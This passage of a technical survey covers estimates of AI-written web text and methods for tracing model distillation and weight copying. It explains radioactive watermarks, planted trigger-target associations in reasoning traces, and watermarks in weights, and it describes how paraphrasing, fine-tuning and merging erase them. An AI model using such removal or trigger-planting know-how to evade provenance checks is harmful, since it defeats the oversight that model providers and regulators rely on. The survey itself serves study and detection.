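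3. It compares the averages with those of human text from before the spread of AI writing. The score is √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)), where x holds the three averages, μ holds their usual values in human text, and Σ describes how they normally vary together.
4. It flags the collection if the score is higher than nearly all the scores of clean samples of the same size.

The score can rank collections by how contaminated they are, but it doesn't give the percentage of text that is synthetic. Myakala and colleagues found that a simple way of setting the threshold produced four times as many false alarms as intended, and corrected this by using separate clean text to set it. In their tests, removing more text than was synthetic risked harming the model. They tested only English and small generators, so the method still needs testing on output from current models.

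### How much of the web AI has written

Visokay and colleagues provide the most thorough estimate so far. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between 2019 and August 2026. Their statistical model uses the same logic as the formula above, but lets the error rates differ by language, type of website and length of text, and includes the uncertainty in the final result. They estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, and that this share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025.

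The Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) also used Common Crawl and Open Pangram but reported the flagged share without correcting it.

| Source | Pages | AI-written or AI-edited |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only, August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026 | 10% |
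| Bestvater and colleagues | English, with a publication date after ChatGPT's release | 35% |

The 35% and 33% figures measure different things, since one covers only new pages and the other covers pages of any age. The fair comparison is between 33% and 10%, which is a large gap for two studies of the same archive with the same classifier.

Correcting Pew's figure for classifier errors closes only a small part of the gap. Pew Research Center found that Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, and Visokay and colleagues found an average detection rate of 72.5% for English AI text. Correcting for both rates raises Pew's 10% to about 12.6%. The corrected figure would reach 33% only if the classifier missed about 72% of AI pages.

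Pew's classifier may have missed more AI writing than the benchmarks suggest, because Pew appears to have used a stricter threshold, judging by its lower flag rate on old pages. The studies also prepared pages differently. Visokay and colleagues extracted each page's main text and skipped pages where it was shorter than 500 characters, whereas Pew used the body text of every sampled page. Menus and other standard text could have caused the classifier to miss some AI writing. The more elaborate model may also overestimate the share. Until somebody runs both methods on the same pages, a builder should treat 10% and 33% as rough limits for English pages.

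Pew also checked its results against Pangram 3.3, an earlier paid model, and the two models agreed on 96% of pages. Most pages are human-written and both models usually classify them that way, so high agreement is expected even by chance. Pew's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.61. This implies that the models would have agreed on about 90% of pages by chance.

Dolezal and colleagues, whom Pew cites, found AI-generated or AI-assisted text on 35% of newly published websites, which matches Pew's 35%. Visokay and colleagues report that an audit by Russell and colleagues found signs of AI use in about 9% of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025, mostly in small local outlets.

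The estimates agree better on where AI text is most common. Visokay and colleagues found it on 29.5% of .com pages and about 6% of .edu and .gov pages, and Pew also found much more on .com. It was also more common on obscure sites, with a share of 27.5% for domains with the fewest links from important sites, compared with 11.6% for the best-connected ones. A corpus made mainly from small commercial sites could therefore contain far more AI text than the web average, even before quality filters change the mix.

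### Relying on older text

A corpus builder can avoid most of these difficulties by using text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Some text from earlier models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 was already on the web, but Pangram 4 flagged only two of 20,100 pages, which suggests that there was very little of it.

Visokay and colleagues counted an average of 1.59 billion usable pages per Common Crawl snapshot. At that rate, the 30 snapshots from 2019 to 2021 would contain about 48 billion pages, although many are repeated captures of the same page.

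The date on which a crawler saved a page is better evidence than the date printed on it, because a website can give a new article an old date. Also, only 10% to 15% of the pages in Pew's samples had a publication date in their code, and Pew warns that they aren't representative of the web. But relying on capture dates excludes old human writing that no crawler saved until recently.

An older corpus also makes the proposed remedy for model collapse easier to apply. A builder who keeps it as a separate, unchanged part of every new training set knows that part is almost entirely human-written and needs to sort only the newer material. The same corpus can serve as the clean reference for SynthSentry and for measuring false positives.

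A corpus contains nothing about events after its last crawl, so builders still need newer pages. They could take more of these pages from sources with less AI text, such as universities and government bodies. But if most of the recent text came from those sites, the corpus would have few examples of how people now write in reviews, hobby forums and local news.

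## Testing whether a model was trained on another model's outputs

A provider that suspects a rival of distilling its model usually can't search the rival's training data, because the rival keeps it private. The provider has to look for evidence in the rival's finished model instead. If the provider's text had a watermark, the rival's model may have learned part of the pattern.

In 2020 Sablayrolles and colleagues called images "radioactive" if they leave a detectable trace in any classifier trained on them. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) found the same effect in language models, using watermarks designed mainly to identify AI text.

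### Why a student learns the pattern

Training a language model makes each token in the training text slightly more likely to follow the words that came before it. Suppose the watermark key puts "overcast" on the green list after "cold and". The teacher then produces "overcast" there more often than it otherwise would, and a student trained on the teacher's text learns the same preference. The student doesn't need the key to learn it, and its developer may not know about the watermark.

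The preference applies only after those words. After "damp and", the key produces an unrelated green list, so what the student learned about "cold and" does not apply. The trace exists only in contexts that occurred in the teacher's text. An ordinary detector therefore works badly on the student's everyday output, because most tokens follow other words and dilute the evidence.

### How the test works

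Sander and colleagues look for the trace where it is most likely to be. If the provider can run the suspect model and see its predictions, the test has four steps:

1. The provider takes watermarked text that the teacher wrote.
2. It feeds the text to the suspect model and notes which token the model predicts at each position.
3. It uses the key and the preceding tokens to rebuild the green list for each position, and checks whether the prediction is on it.
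4. It compares the number of green predictions with the number expected by chance, using the green-list score from the section on paraphrase.

This version of the test is efficient because it uses the suspect model's predictions on contexts that the watermark has already shaped, so the model doesn't have to generate any text. Anyone can run it on an open-weight model.

If the suspect model is closed, the teacher's provider can only send it prompts and read the replies. The provider sends instructions like those the teacher answered, then scores a token only if the words before it also occur in the teacher's watermarked text. In one comparison, this filter lowered the p-value from about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹² after 75,000 scored tokens.

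The choice of test text also depends on the provider's records. If the rival used an identifiable account and the provider kept the replies, the provider can test the suspect model on text that may have been in its training set. If the rival spread its requests over many accounts, the provider has to generate new watermarked text of the same kind and hope that it shares enough short phrases with the training data. Sander and colleagues consider the second case the most realistic.

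### Why repeated contexts must not count

The test scores each combination of context and token only once, because a key always gives the same result for the same combination. If a model predicts "overcast" after "cold and" a thousand times, counting each prediction as separate evidence would make the result look far too certain.

Copying causes a less obvious error, because language models tend to reuse phrases they have just read. If the teacher's text contains "cold and overcast" early on, the suspect may predict "overcast" the next time it reads "cold and", even if it never trained on the teacher's text. The teacher's watermark made the phrase green, so the test would wrongly count this prediction as evidence of training. To avoid this, the test skips any position whose preceding words have already appeared in the prompt or in the text the model is reading.

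Without this rule, the test produces false positives. When Sander and colleagues removed only duplicate combinations, a closed model with no exposure to the watermark got an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰. With both rules, the average was 0.42 for closed models and 0.46 for open ones, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

### How many tokens a test needs

Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green and the student predicts green tokens 26% of the time instead of 25%. For a score of z standard deviations, the number of independent tokens needed is

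N = z² × g(1 − g) / d²,

where g is the green share expected by chance and d is the student's excess. A p-value of 10⁻⁵ corresponds to a z of about 4.26. With g = 0.25 and d = 0.01, N is about 34,000. About half of such tests would still fall short, and for nine in ten to succeed the provider would need about 58,000 tokens.

The number of tokens required grows quickly as the trace gets weaker. Detecting an excess of half a percentage point takes 136,000 tokens, and detecting a tenth of a point takes 3.4 million. If the excess shrinks in proportion to the share of watermarked training text, cutting that share to a tenth raises the number of tokens required a hundredfold. The provider may run out of new contexts before collecting that many. In Sander and colleagues' tests, p-values stopped improving beyond a certain number of tokens.

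As with pooled tests of a corpus, small errors in the chance rate matter more in large tests. Suppose the assumed chance rate is 25%, but a model that wasn't trained on the provider's text predicts green tokens 25.1% of the time. On two million tokens, the test would give a p-value of about 0.0005. A provider should therefore run the same test on several models that can't have seen its text.

### What the 2024 experiments found

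Sander and colleagues had Llama-2-chat write 100,000 instruction-and-answer pairs, totaling about 14 million tokens. They mixed watermarked and ordinary pairs in different proportions and fine-tuned Llama-1 on each mixture. Both models had 7 billion parameters.

| Access to the suspect model | Provider kept the training text | Provider doesn't have the training text |
|---|---|---|
| Open | p < 10⁻³⁰ with 1% watermarked | p < 10⁻⁵ with 5% watermarked |
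| Closed | p < 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% watermarked | p < 10⁻⁵ needs about 10% watermarked |

The result for 5% depends on several favourable conditions. The researchers could see the student's predictions and scored 225,000 of them. They knew the training data consisted of English instructions and could generate more like them. The watermark was strong enough to detect in about 100 tokens of the teacher's text, and the student went through the data three times. Nobody had paraphrased the text or trained the student further. The experiment also covered only fine-tuning, on millions of tokens. Pretraining uses trillions, so the same amount of watermarked text would be a tiny share of the data.

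Incomplete records still help. With 5% of the training text watermarked, the typical p-value was about 10⁻⁶ when only 0.1% of the provider's stored text had gone into training. It fell to 10⁻¹⁶ when 5% of the stored text had, and below 10⁻³⁰ when 10% had.

Detection becomes much weaker as the watermark uses more preceding tokens. The researchers scored 30,000 tokens from closed models trained entirely on watermarked text. The typical p-value for the green-list watermark was 10⁻⁴⁴ with one preceding token, 10⁻¹⁰ with two, and only 0.04 with four. Longer sequences recur less often, so the student model has fewer examples of each to learn from, and the provider's test text shares fewer of them with the training data.

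That is a problem for detecting distillation of Claude, whose watermark, according to Raschka, uses the four previous words. Testing millions of tokens might compensate, but the strong results for watermarks that use fewer previous words don't establish how well a test would work for Claude.

### TextSeal and distilled reasoning

Distillers often want a teacher model's reasoning trace, the step-by-step working before the final answer, because it teaches a student model more than the answer alone. In their work on TextSeal, the Meta watermark described earlier, Sander and colleagues tested whether watermarks in such traces carry over to a student trained on them.

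The researchers gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 5,000 maths problems and kept only complete traces with correct answers, which left 2,352 traces for TextSeal. They then trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-3B on those traces. For the test, they fed the same traces back to Qwen2.5-3B and scored between 1.4 and 2.2 million predictions for each watermark.

TextSeal gave a p-value of 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ when positions where several tokens were plausible got more weight, and 2.1 × 10⁻⁸⁴ without weighting. SynthID-Text and Gumbel-max, the method TextSeal builds on, also left clear traces. The SynthID-Text result is the most relevant to current products because Claude uses a version of that scheme, though the experiment used three preceding tokens.

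This was an easy test because every training trace had a watermark, and the researchers had the exact training text and could see the student's predictions. The extreme p-value shows that the effect is real under those conditions, but it gives little idea of what a provider would find if its text made up 2% of a rival's training data.

The watermark also didn't stop the student from learning. Its accuracy on a set of school maths problems rose from 64.5% to 79.9% after training on TextSeal traces, and to 75.5% after training on unwatermarked ones. *Watermark Basins* (2026) repeated the comparison with the same teacher and student models, averaging over 100 students with different keys, and found that students learned as well from watermarked traces as from clean ones. This kind of watermark can provide evidence of distillation, but it gives a distiller no reason to stop unless the evidence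 has consequences.

### MarkTune and marks in the weights

The watermarks above are added while a model generates text, so a user who downloads the weights can generate text without them. *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) puts the watermark in the weights instead. It adds a little random noise, drawn from a secret key, to some of the weights, then fine-tunes the model, rewarding text that the detector can recognise and penalising text of poor quality.

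The detector calculates how the original model's weights would have to change to make a given text more likely. If that change aligns with the secret noise more closely than chance would explain, the text probably came from the marked model. For unmarked text, the score follows a standard normal distribution, so the false-positive rate is known.

The detector identified 98.2% of 200-token news passages from a marked Llama2-7B, at a false-positive rate of 1%. It identified 91.6% of the passages from a student model of the same size and architecture. The mark could therefore be detected in single short passages from the student, whereas the radioactivity tests needed tens of thousands of tokens or more.

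The method of distillation probably explains much of the difference. The student learned from the teacher's full probabilities for every next token, which contain far more information than the chosen token alone. Anyone who downloads an open-weight teacher can get those probabilities, but a rival who collects a chatbot's replies gets only the text. The MarkTune result doesn't show what would happen in that second case.

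### Teaching the student a secret response

Another approach is to hide a fact or habit in the teacher model's answers and later test the suspected student for it, much as some publishers use invisible Unicode marks. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, used a second language model to rewrite a teacher's reasoning traces and insert a secret association between a trigger and a target in 10% of them. The tester gives the student the trigger and checks whether it produces the target.

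The table shows how often the test, using 5 or 20 queries, identified students trained on the rewritten traces. It also shows results for an ordinary green-list watermark in all of the traces.

| Student | Rewritten traces, 5 queries | Rewritten traces, 20 queries | Green list, 5 queries | Green list, 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
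| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98% | 100% | 39% | 88% |

The test produced no false alarms on students trained on clean traces, except for a 2% rate on Llama-3.1-8B with 20 queries. Those rates come from 100 sets of random prompts per student, not from 100 independently trained models, so they don't establish how often the test would wrongly implicate a company.

The comparison is also unfair to the green list, because 20 replies contain far too few tokens for a statistical trace that usually needs tens of thousands. The secret association still has a considerable practical advantage, since 20 questions cost almost nothing and look like ordinary use. But the provider has to insert irrelevant material into its customers' answers.

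### Marks in how a model converses

In *Asking Back*, Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) used a habit visible to users. They told a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to end its answers with a follow-up question about the user's situation, then trained small student models on those answers. The full study included 63 students from three model families and 35,343 test replies, which another language model checked for the habit.

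The teacher asked such a question in 90.9% of its replies. The students reached 88.9% of that rate in the Gemma family, 80.9% in OLMo and 45.2% in Qwen. Students trained on ordinary answers did so at rates of only 0% to 1.7%. When only about a fifth of the training answers had the habit, students still asked such a question in 16% to 32% of replies.

But many chatbots already end their answers with follow-up questions, so the habit alone is poor evidence of which model was the teacher. A developer could also delete the last sentence of each answer before training. Yang and colleagues paraphrased only the users' prompts and left rewriting the teacher's answers to future work. This is a serious gap because a distiller trains on the answers.

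They also report that a green-list watermark survived distillation from a genome model with 500 million parameters to one with 100 million. Inheritance therefore doesn't seem to depend on anything particular to human language.

### A mark that passes through scores

In all of these experiments, the student is trained on text the teacher generated. Some developers instead have the student generate its own answers and use a stronger model only to grade them. Training then makes highly graded answers more likely. No teacher text enters the training set, so a text watermark cannot reach the student.

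Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Radioactive Feedback*, put the mark in the grades. The provider first chooses a secret set of preferences between acceptable alternatives, such as "So" over "Therefore" before a conclusion, or one programming strategy over another. The grader then handles each answer as follows:

1. It gives the answer an ordinary score from 0 to 100.
2. If the score is at least 60 and the answer shows one of the two alternatives, it adds 5 points for the preferred one or subtracts 5 for the other.
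3. It returns the final score, which stays between 0 and 100, without explaining the adjustment.

The adjustment can't reverse the order of two answers whose scores differ by more than 10 points, so quality still matters most. But over many rounds of training, the student picks up the preferences.

To test a suspect, the provider sends it new problems and computes

T = (preferred − opposite) / n,

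where n is the number of problems, and the other two terms count correct answers that show the preferred and the opposite alternative. It compares T with the results of 100 reference models that never received the marked grades. The test identified all eight marked students and none of 40 models from other families. The weakest marked student still scored 5.1 percentage points above the highest reference model in its comparison.

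Because the p-value depends on the suspect's rank among 100 reference models, it can't go below 1/101, or about 1%. All eight marked students got that value. A p-value of 1% strongly supports a suspicion, but it is much weaker evidence than 10⁻⁵ if a provider tests many companies. The test raised no false alarms among 40 models, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7%. The p-value is valid only if an innocent suspect would behave like the reference models, which is hard to ensure when the provider doesn't know how the suspect was made.

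### Image generators

Evidence for inheritance is much weaker for image generators. In the diffusion experiment described earlier, Meintz and colleagues couldn't detect any of their four marks in the trained model's output. HMARK was later designed to solve this problem.

Text watermarks have an advantage here because the pattern consists of the tokens that a language model learns to predict, so the training objective rewards learning it. A pixel watermark is designed to make no visible difference, and a generator can learn to make good pictures without it. Some image generators are more like language models because they predict image tokens one after another, and Meintz and colleagues designed their watermark, WIAR, for that type. But no result for images is yet comparable to the language-model tests, and a mark that is readable in a provider's own pictures may not appear in a student model's.

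### What weakens the trace

Further training weakens the trace but doesn't necessarily remove it. Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a student model on text that was 10% watermarked, then fine-tuned it again on human-written conversations. The typical p-value in the open test rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still strong evidence. A weaker original trace might not have been detectable after the second fine-tuning.

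Detection is also generally easier when the student fits the teacher's text more closely. When all the training data was watermarked, full fine-tuning gave a p-value of about 10⁻³² after 10,000 scored predictions, while training only a small set of added parameters gave 10⁻¹¹. One pass through the data left a weaker trace than three.

The trace can also be harder to detect when the test prompts are in a different language from the training data. In a closed test of a student trained on watermarked English, English prompts gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁰, while prompts in other languages gave values from about 10⁻⁸ to 0.008. A provider that doesn't know what a rival collected can test several languages and subjects and combine the p-values.

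The score-based marks lasted well under ordinary training. In Li and colleagues' study, preferences about solution strategies were almost unchanged after 1,024 further steps, while preferences about superficial features such as wording faded more. Training that targeted the mark weakened it far more, reducing its effect in the largest student model from about 15 percentage points to 1.8.

Paraphrasing the training text is the most important weakness of word-choice watermarks, because it removes the pattern before the student is trained on it. If a rewriter leaves the pattern in a fifth of the tokens, as in the earlier example, and the student's bias shrinks in proportion, the number of tokens needed rises from the 34,000 in the example above to about 850,000.

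According to *DITTO* (An, Park and colleagues, 2025), Pan and colleagues found in *Can LLM watermarks robustly prevent unauthorized knowledge distillation?* (2025) that a distiller can largely erase the inherited signal, either by paraphrasing the training text or by counteracting the learned bias when the student generates text. Yang and colleagues add that paraphrasing leaves the knowledge in the text intact, so the distiller can remove the evidence and still benefit from the text. Token-based watermarks therefore do not robustly prevent unauthorized distillation.

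By contrast, Ma and colleagues found that their secret associations became easier to detect after paraphrasing. This is plausible because an association can survive a change of wording. But they used Parrot, a paraphraser from 2021, and a current model that rewrites a trace for clarity might drop an irrelevant statement.

The same researchers also tried to prevent distillation by rewriting traces to make them poor training material. Students trained on the rewritten traces scored below 20% on two maths benchmarks, up to 61 percentage points worse than students trained on clean traces, while the teacher's own answers became more accurate. Xu, Robey and colleagues note that companies already use a simpler defence, hiding the reasoning of leading models, but that this makes the models less transparent to ordinary users and doesn't always prevent distillation.

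### What a positive result proves

A valid positive result shows that the suspect model, or an earlier model whose weights it inherited, was trained on text containing the provider's pattern. It doesn't show that anyone intended to copy the teacher model. The developer may have scraped web pages written partly with the teacher, used the teacher to clean up human articles, or bought data from a supplier that did either. The p-value also doesn't measure how much of the text was involved, because it depends on the number of tokens tested and how well the provider knew the training data as well.

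The watermark pattern may not have come from the teacher. An et al. showed that because student models inherit their teachers' watermarks, someone can train a student to produce text that a detector wrongly attributes to the teacher. A suspect model trained on that text could test positive for the wrong provider.

Stored replies can help rule out some of these explanations. Suppose a provider sent a million replies to one suspicious account and a million similar ones to other customers, and none of them appeared on the web. If the trace is much stronger for the suspicious account's replies, accidental scraping and imitation by an outsider are both unlikely explanations. The provider would still need other evidence to connect the account to the company. It can make this comparison only if it has kept the replies, which conflicts with promises to delete customers' data.

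### What a negative result proves

A negative result proves much less, because the teacher's text may have had no watermark at the time, the distiller may have paraphrased it, or that text may have been too small a share of the training data. The provider may also have tested too few tokens or the wrong kind of text.

A provider can make a negative result more useful by measuring how much watermarked training data its test can detect. It could distil its own model into several students, using training data that is 1%, 5% or 10% watermarked, and run the same test on each. If the test identified nearly all the students with 5%, a negative result for a similar suspect model would be good evidence that watermarked text made up less than 5% of its training data. It would not be evidence against training on paraphrased text.

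### The dispute over Chinese labs

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, which *How To Catch a Distilled Model* describes as providing "substantial evidence". On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026).

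The parties disagree about whether distillation is wrong and how much it matters. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that Chinese officials had defended it in July talks as a standard technique. An unnamed American official said Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation isn't in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models.

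Watermarks in Claude's text can't have contributed to the February evidence, because Anthropic only began marking text in August. The September accusation came weeks after that, so it must also have concerned models trained mostly or entirely on unmarked Claude text. The dispute doesn't appear to have involved any published watermark test of a Chinese model.

Google's models are a possible exception because Gemini already used SynthID-Text in 2024. Google could in principle use its key to test whether a rival's model was trained on older Gemini text. OpenAI is less able to run such a test because it marks text from its API only when the customer asks, and a customer training a model on that text has no reason to ask.

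Another kind of evidence is a model introducing itself as Claude. *How To Catch a Distilled Model* opens with a joke about this. The evidence is suggestive but weak, because many Claude conversations are on the public web, and a model could learn the name from them without anyone having collected data from Anthropic.

Future disputes could be different. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* explains that Claude's watermark also covers text from its API, which is a convenient way to collect training data in bulk. DeepSeek and Alibaba have released the weights of many of their models, which would allow the more sensitive open test. Anthropic says it watermarks text to comply with the EU AI Act and doesn't mention distillation, but the method would still allow it to run such a test.

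Outsiders would have trouble checking the result, because Anthropic would be making the accusation while also holding the key and any stored replies. A court or regulator would have good reason to ask an independent laboratory to run the test with that key on both the suspected model and comparable models that predate the watermark.

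## Tracing a model whose weights have been modified

If a model's weights are public, a developer can copy and alter them instead of distilling the model. An altered copy shares much more with the original than a distilled student does, so an investigator has more to compare. But the copy's outputs usually lack any watermark that the provider adds on its own servers.

### Why the usual watermark disappears

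A language model's weights only determine a probability for each possible next token. Separate software picks the token and adds watermarks like Claude's and Gemini's as it does so, but anyone who runs downloaded weights can use software that doesn't add one. Some image generators also add their watermark in a separate step, which Rebuffi and colleagues note a user can remove by deleting one line of code.

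A lasting mark in an open-weight model therefore has to change the probabilities, which means changing the weights. The EU Code encourages model makers to add such a mark but doesn't require it.

### Putting a mark into the weights

One method deliberately uses radioactivity. The developer applies an ordinary watermark to a teacher model, then trains a copy to imitate either the teacher's watermarked text or its altered probabilities for every token. The copy then favours green tokens without extra software, and the ordinary detector works on its text.

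Another method edits the weights directly. GaussMark adds the secret random noise that MarkTune starts from. Unremovable adds a fixed random number to each token's final score, so it favours the same tokens in every context. It is easy to remove from current models because they have no parameters for these numbers. The developer has to add them, and a user can disable them.

### What each modification does

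In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025), Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues put several marks into Llama-2-7B and then modified the model in common ways. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. Pruning sets some weights to zero. Merging combines the weights of two models, in this case the marked model and its unmarked original. Fine-tuning trains the model further, either by changing all the weights or by adding a small adapter.

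Each modified model generated 100 passages of 200 tokens. The table shows how many passages the detector flagged at a false-positive rate of 5%, which is more lenient than the rate in most of the earlier tests.

| Modification | Distilled green list | GaussMark | Unremovable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Quantisation to 4 bits | 98–99% | 95–97% | 98–99% |
| Pruning half the weights | 98–100% | 91–97% | Not tested |
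| Merging, 50% original model | 50% | 68% | 93% |
| Merging, 70% original model | 17% | 33% | 83% |
| Adapter tuning on maths, 2,500 steps | 99% | 96% | 95% |
| Full tuning on maths, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% | 51% |
| Full tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% | 24% |
| Full tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% | 23% |

Quantisation and pruning did little damage to the mark because both are designed to preserve the model's behaviour, which includes the mark. Merging with the original model weakens the mark. Fine-tuning on unmarked text does the most damage because it trains the model to predict text without the pattern.

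These rates apply to single passages. An investigator who has the suspect model can generate as many passages as they need. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a detection rate of 22% at a 5% false-positive rate means the average passage scores about 0.9 standard deviations above chance. The combined score of 100 such passages would be almost nine standard deviations above chance. A mark too weak to identify one article could still identify the model, as long as comparable unmarked models score at chance with the same key.

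Longer training on marked text helps the mark survive later fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues distilled a green-list watermark into two versions of a small GPT-2-type model, one using 40 million tokens and the other 9 billion. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on maths, the detector found the watermark in 66% of passages from the 40-million-token version and 91% from the 9-billion-token version. After the same amount of fine-tuning on web text, the figures were 73% and 84%. Training a large model on that much marked text would be expensive, and the benefit might not be the same.

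### Why the mark fades fastest on the tuned task

The preferences in a distilled watermark are tied to particular preceding words, and fine-tuning mostly changes predictions in contexts like those in the new training data. Fine-tuning on unmarked maths solutions will weaken the preferences that follow mathematical phrases, but it should have little effect on how the model describes the weather. Fine-tuning on web text weakens the mark almost everywhere because the text covers so many subjects.

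*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) tested watermark detection after tuning Llama-2-7B on instructions and answers. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector still found a distilled green-list mark in 95% of news passages, but in only 9% of answers to instructions. For GaussMark, the rates were 78% and 30%. Part of the gap may arise because some answers probably allow fewer alternative words than news writing does.

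Tuning also reduces watermark detection outside the tuned subject. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026), tuning on German reduced detection from 99% to 14% in German and from 99% to 35% in English.

An investigator who can prompt the suspect model should therefore ask about subjects far from its specialty. Someone who only has text found online can't choose the subject, and text from a model tuned for customer service will mostly be customer-service replies.

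### Training a mark to survive merging

Merging is popular because it combines the skills of several models without further training. Scharff and colleagues count more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. They designed a training method that simulates a merge at every step:

1. It draws a random share α between 0.1 and 1.
2. It builds a temporary model with the weights αθ + (1 − α)θ₀, where θ is the model in training and θ₀ is the unmarked original.
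3. It measures how far the temporary model's predictions are from those of a watermarked teacher.
4. It adjusts θ to reduce that difference.

The model thus learns a mark that can still appear when its weights make up as little as a tenth of the merge.

To test the method, the researchers marked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, tuned one copy on maths and another on German, and merged the two in equal parts. The table gives detection rates at a false-positive rate of 1%.

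| Text | Ordinary distilled mark, after merging | Merge-trained mark, after merging | Merge-trained mark, better of the two parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35% | 47% | 36% |
| German | 22% | 70% | 40% |
| Maths | 8% | 53% | 29% |

With merge training, the merged model carried a stronger mark than either parent. This is possible because both parents started from the same marked weights, and averaging roughly halves the changes from each parent's tuning. The ordinary mark didn't recover under the same conditions.

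The gain was even larger when the researchers merged a marked model in equal parts with its unmarked original. Without merge training, detection of two other distilled watermarks fell from about 90% to 7% and 2%, but merge training kept detection of both near 88%. On a smaller Qwen model, merge training raised detection of the green-list mark only from 27% to 45%.

Merge training gives little protection against fine-tuning alone. After the model was fine-tuned on maths, the detector found the merge-trained mark in 24% of maths texts, compared with 21% for the ordinary mark. Both marks also made the model's writing less natural as judged by perplexity, a common measure of how poorly another model predicts the text. Perplexity rose from 3.8 to 5.4 with the ordinary mark and to 5.7 with merge training.

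### How OpenStamp works

OpenStamp changes only a model's unembedding layer, the final layer, which converts the model's internal state into a score for every token. It adds a matrix ΔW to that layer, built from three parts:

ΔW = G S P.

P transforms the internal state so that passages with similar meanings get similar values. S uses those values to approximately select one of a fixed set of green lists, and G raises the scores of the tokens on that list. Selecting the list by meaning limits the damage from paraphrasing, as in other semantic watermarks. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Bakshi and colleagues detected 91% of paraphrased passages from Llama-2-7B and 79% from Mistral-7B.

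The detector compares how likely the marked and original models are to produce the text. For a text of T tokens, the score is

(1/T) × Σ ln(p_marked / p_original),

where the two probabilities are those that the models give to each token. Text from the marked model tends to score higher.

Detection stayed at 100% after quantisation. After instruction tuning, the detector found the mark in 100% of news passages and 70% of answers. Further adapter training on web text weakened the mark. Over 2,500 steps, though, it stayed easier to detect than the distilled green list, GaussMark and Unremovable.

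An attacker could also discard the marked layer and train a new one. When Bakshi and colleagues tried this, the attacked model's perplexity was still 352 after 800 million tokens of training, compared with 15 for the marked model, so the attack had ruined the model's text.

The developer has to keep the original weights private, because anyone with both versions could subtract one from the other and recover ΔW. This rules out models that are already public, so the marked versions of four popular open models that Bakshi and colleagues released can serve only as demonstrations.

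The score also has no p-value, because its usual level in unmarked text depends on who or what wrote it. A developer would need to set the threshold using unmarked text similar to the text being tested.

MarkTune avoids the second problem because it keeps GaussMark's statistical test. Zhao and colleagues found that MarkTune's mark faded no faster than GaussMark's during adapter training. It was also easier to detect at the start, with a detection rate of 96% on Qwen3-4B compared with 79% for GaussMark, and remained substantially detectable after 1,500 steps.

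### Image generators that learn a mark

Rebuffi and colleagues got a diffusion model to learn a mark, which Meintz and colleagues had failed to do. They embedded the same 64-bit message in every training latent and continued training the model on those latents.

The detector recovered 94.78% of the message bits from the new model's pictures, averaged over a range of edits. It recovered 95.18% when separate software added the mark to each latent, so the model had learned almost all of the mark's robustness. For a generator that predicts image tokens, the detector recovered 89.13% when the model had learned the mark and 90.60% when separate software added it.

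These results come from developers marking their own models. They don't show that a rival who collects finished pictures would inherit the mark, because the rival's encoder could remove it first.

Later fine-tuning weakens the mark. Rebuffi and colleagues trained adapters for both generators on 50 unmarked pictures of one type of object. After 2,500 steps at a low learning rate, bit accuracy was 82% for the diffusion model and 76% for the token model. At a learning rate ten times higher, it fell to 70% and 65%. The one-in-a-million rule requires 80% for a 64-bit mark, so most single pictures from three of the four fine-tuned models would probably fail.

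A developer can instead put the mark in the decoder, which turns latents into pixels. This gave 96.77% bit accuracy for the diffusion model, and tuning the generator doesn't affect the mark. But a user can replace the decoder, so the mark offers little protection if an unmarked decoder is already public.

### Comparing weights

Most public models carry no planted mark, but their weights can still reveal a common origin. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately will have very different weights even if they have the same design and similar abilities. Fine-tuning, by contrast, usually changes a model's weights only slightly.

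Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, describe a free tool that uses this. It works as follows:

1. It downloads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model's weights, always from the same positions. A complete 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 15 gigabytes.
2. It compares the sample with stored samples from 37 base models in four ways. These are how much the weights vary from layer to layer, the values of some small vectors, the similarity of individual weights, and the singular values of some layers, which summarise a matrix and don't change when someone reorders or rotates it.
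3. It combines the results into a probability that one model descends from the other. At 0.90 or above it reports a match, and from 0.50 to 0.90 it calls the evidence suggestive.

The similarity of individual weights is their cosine,

Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²),

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the weights at the same position in the two models. It is close to 1 for a copy and close to 0 for an unrelated model. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

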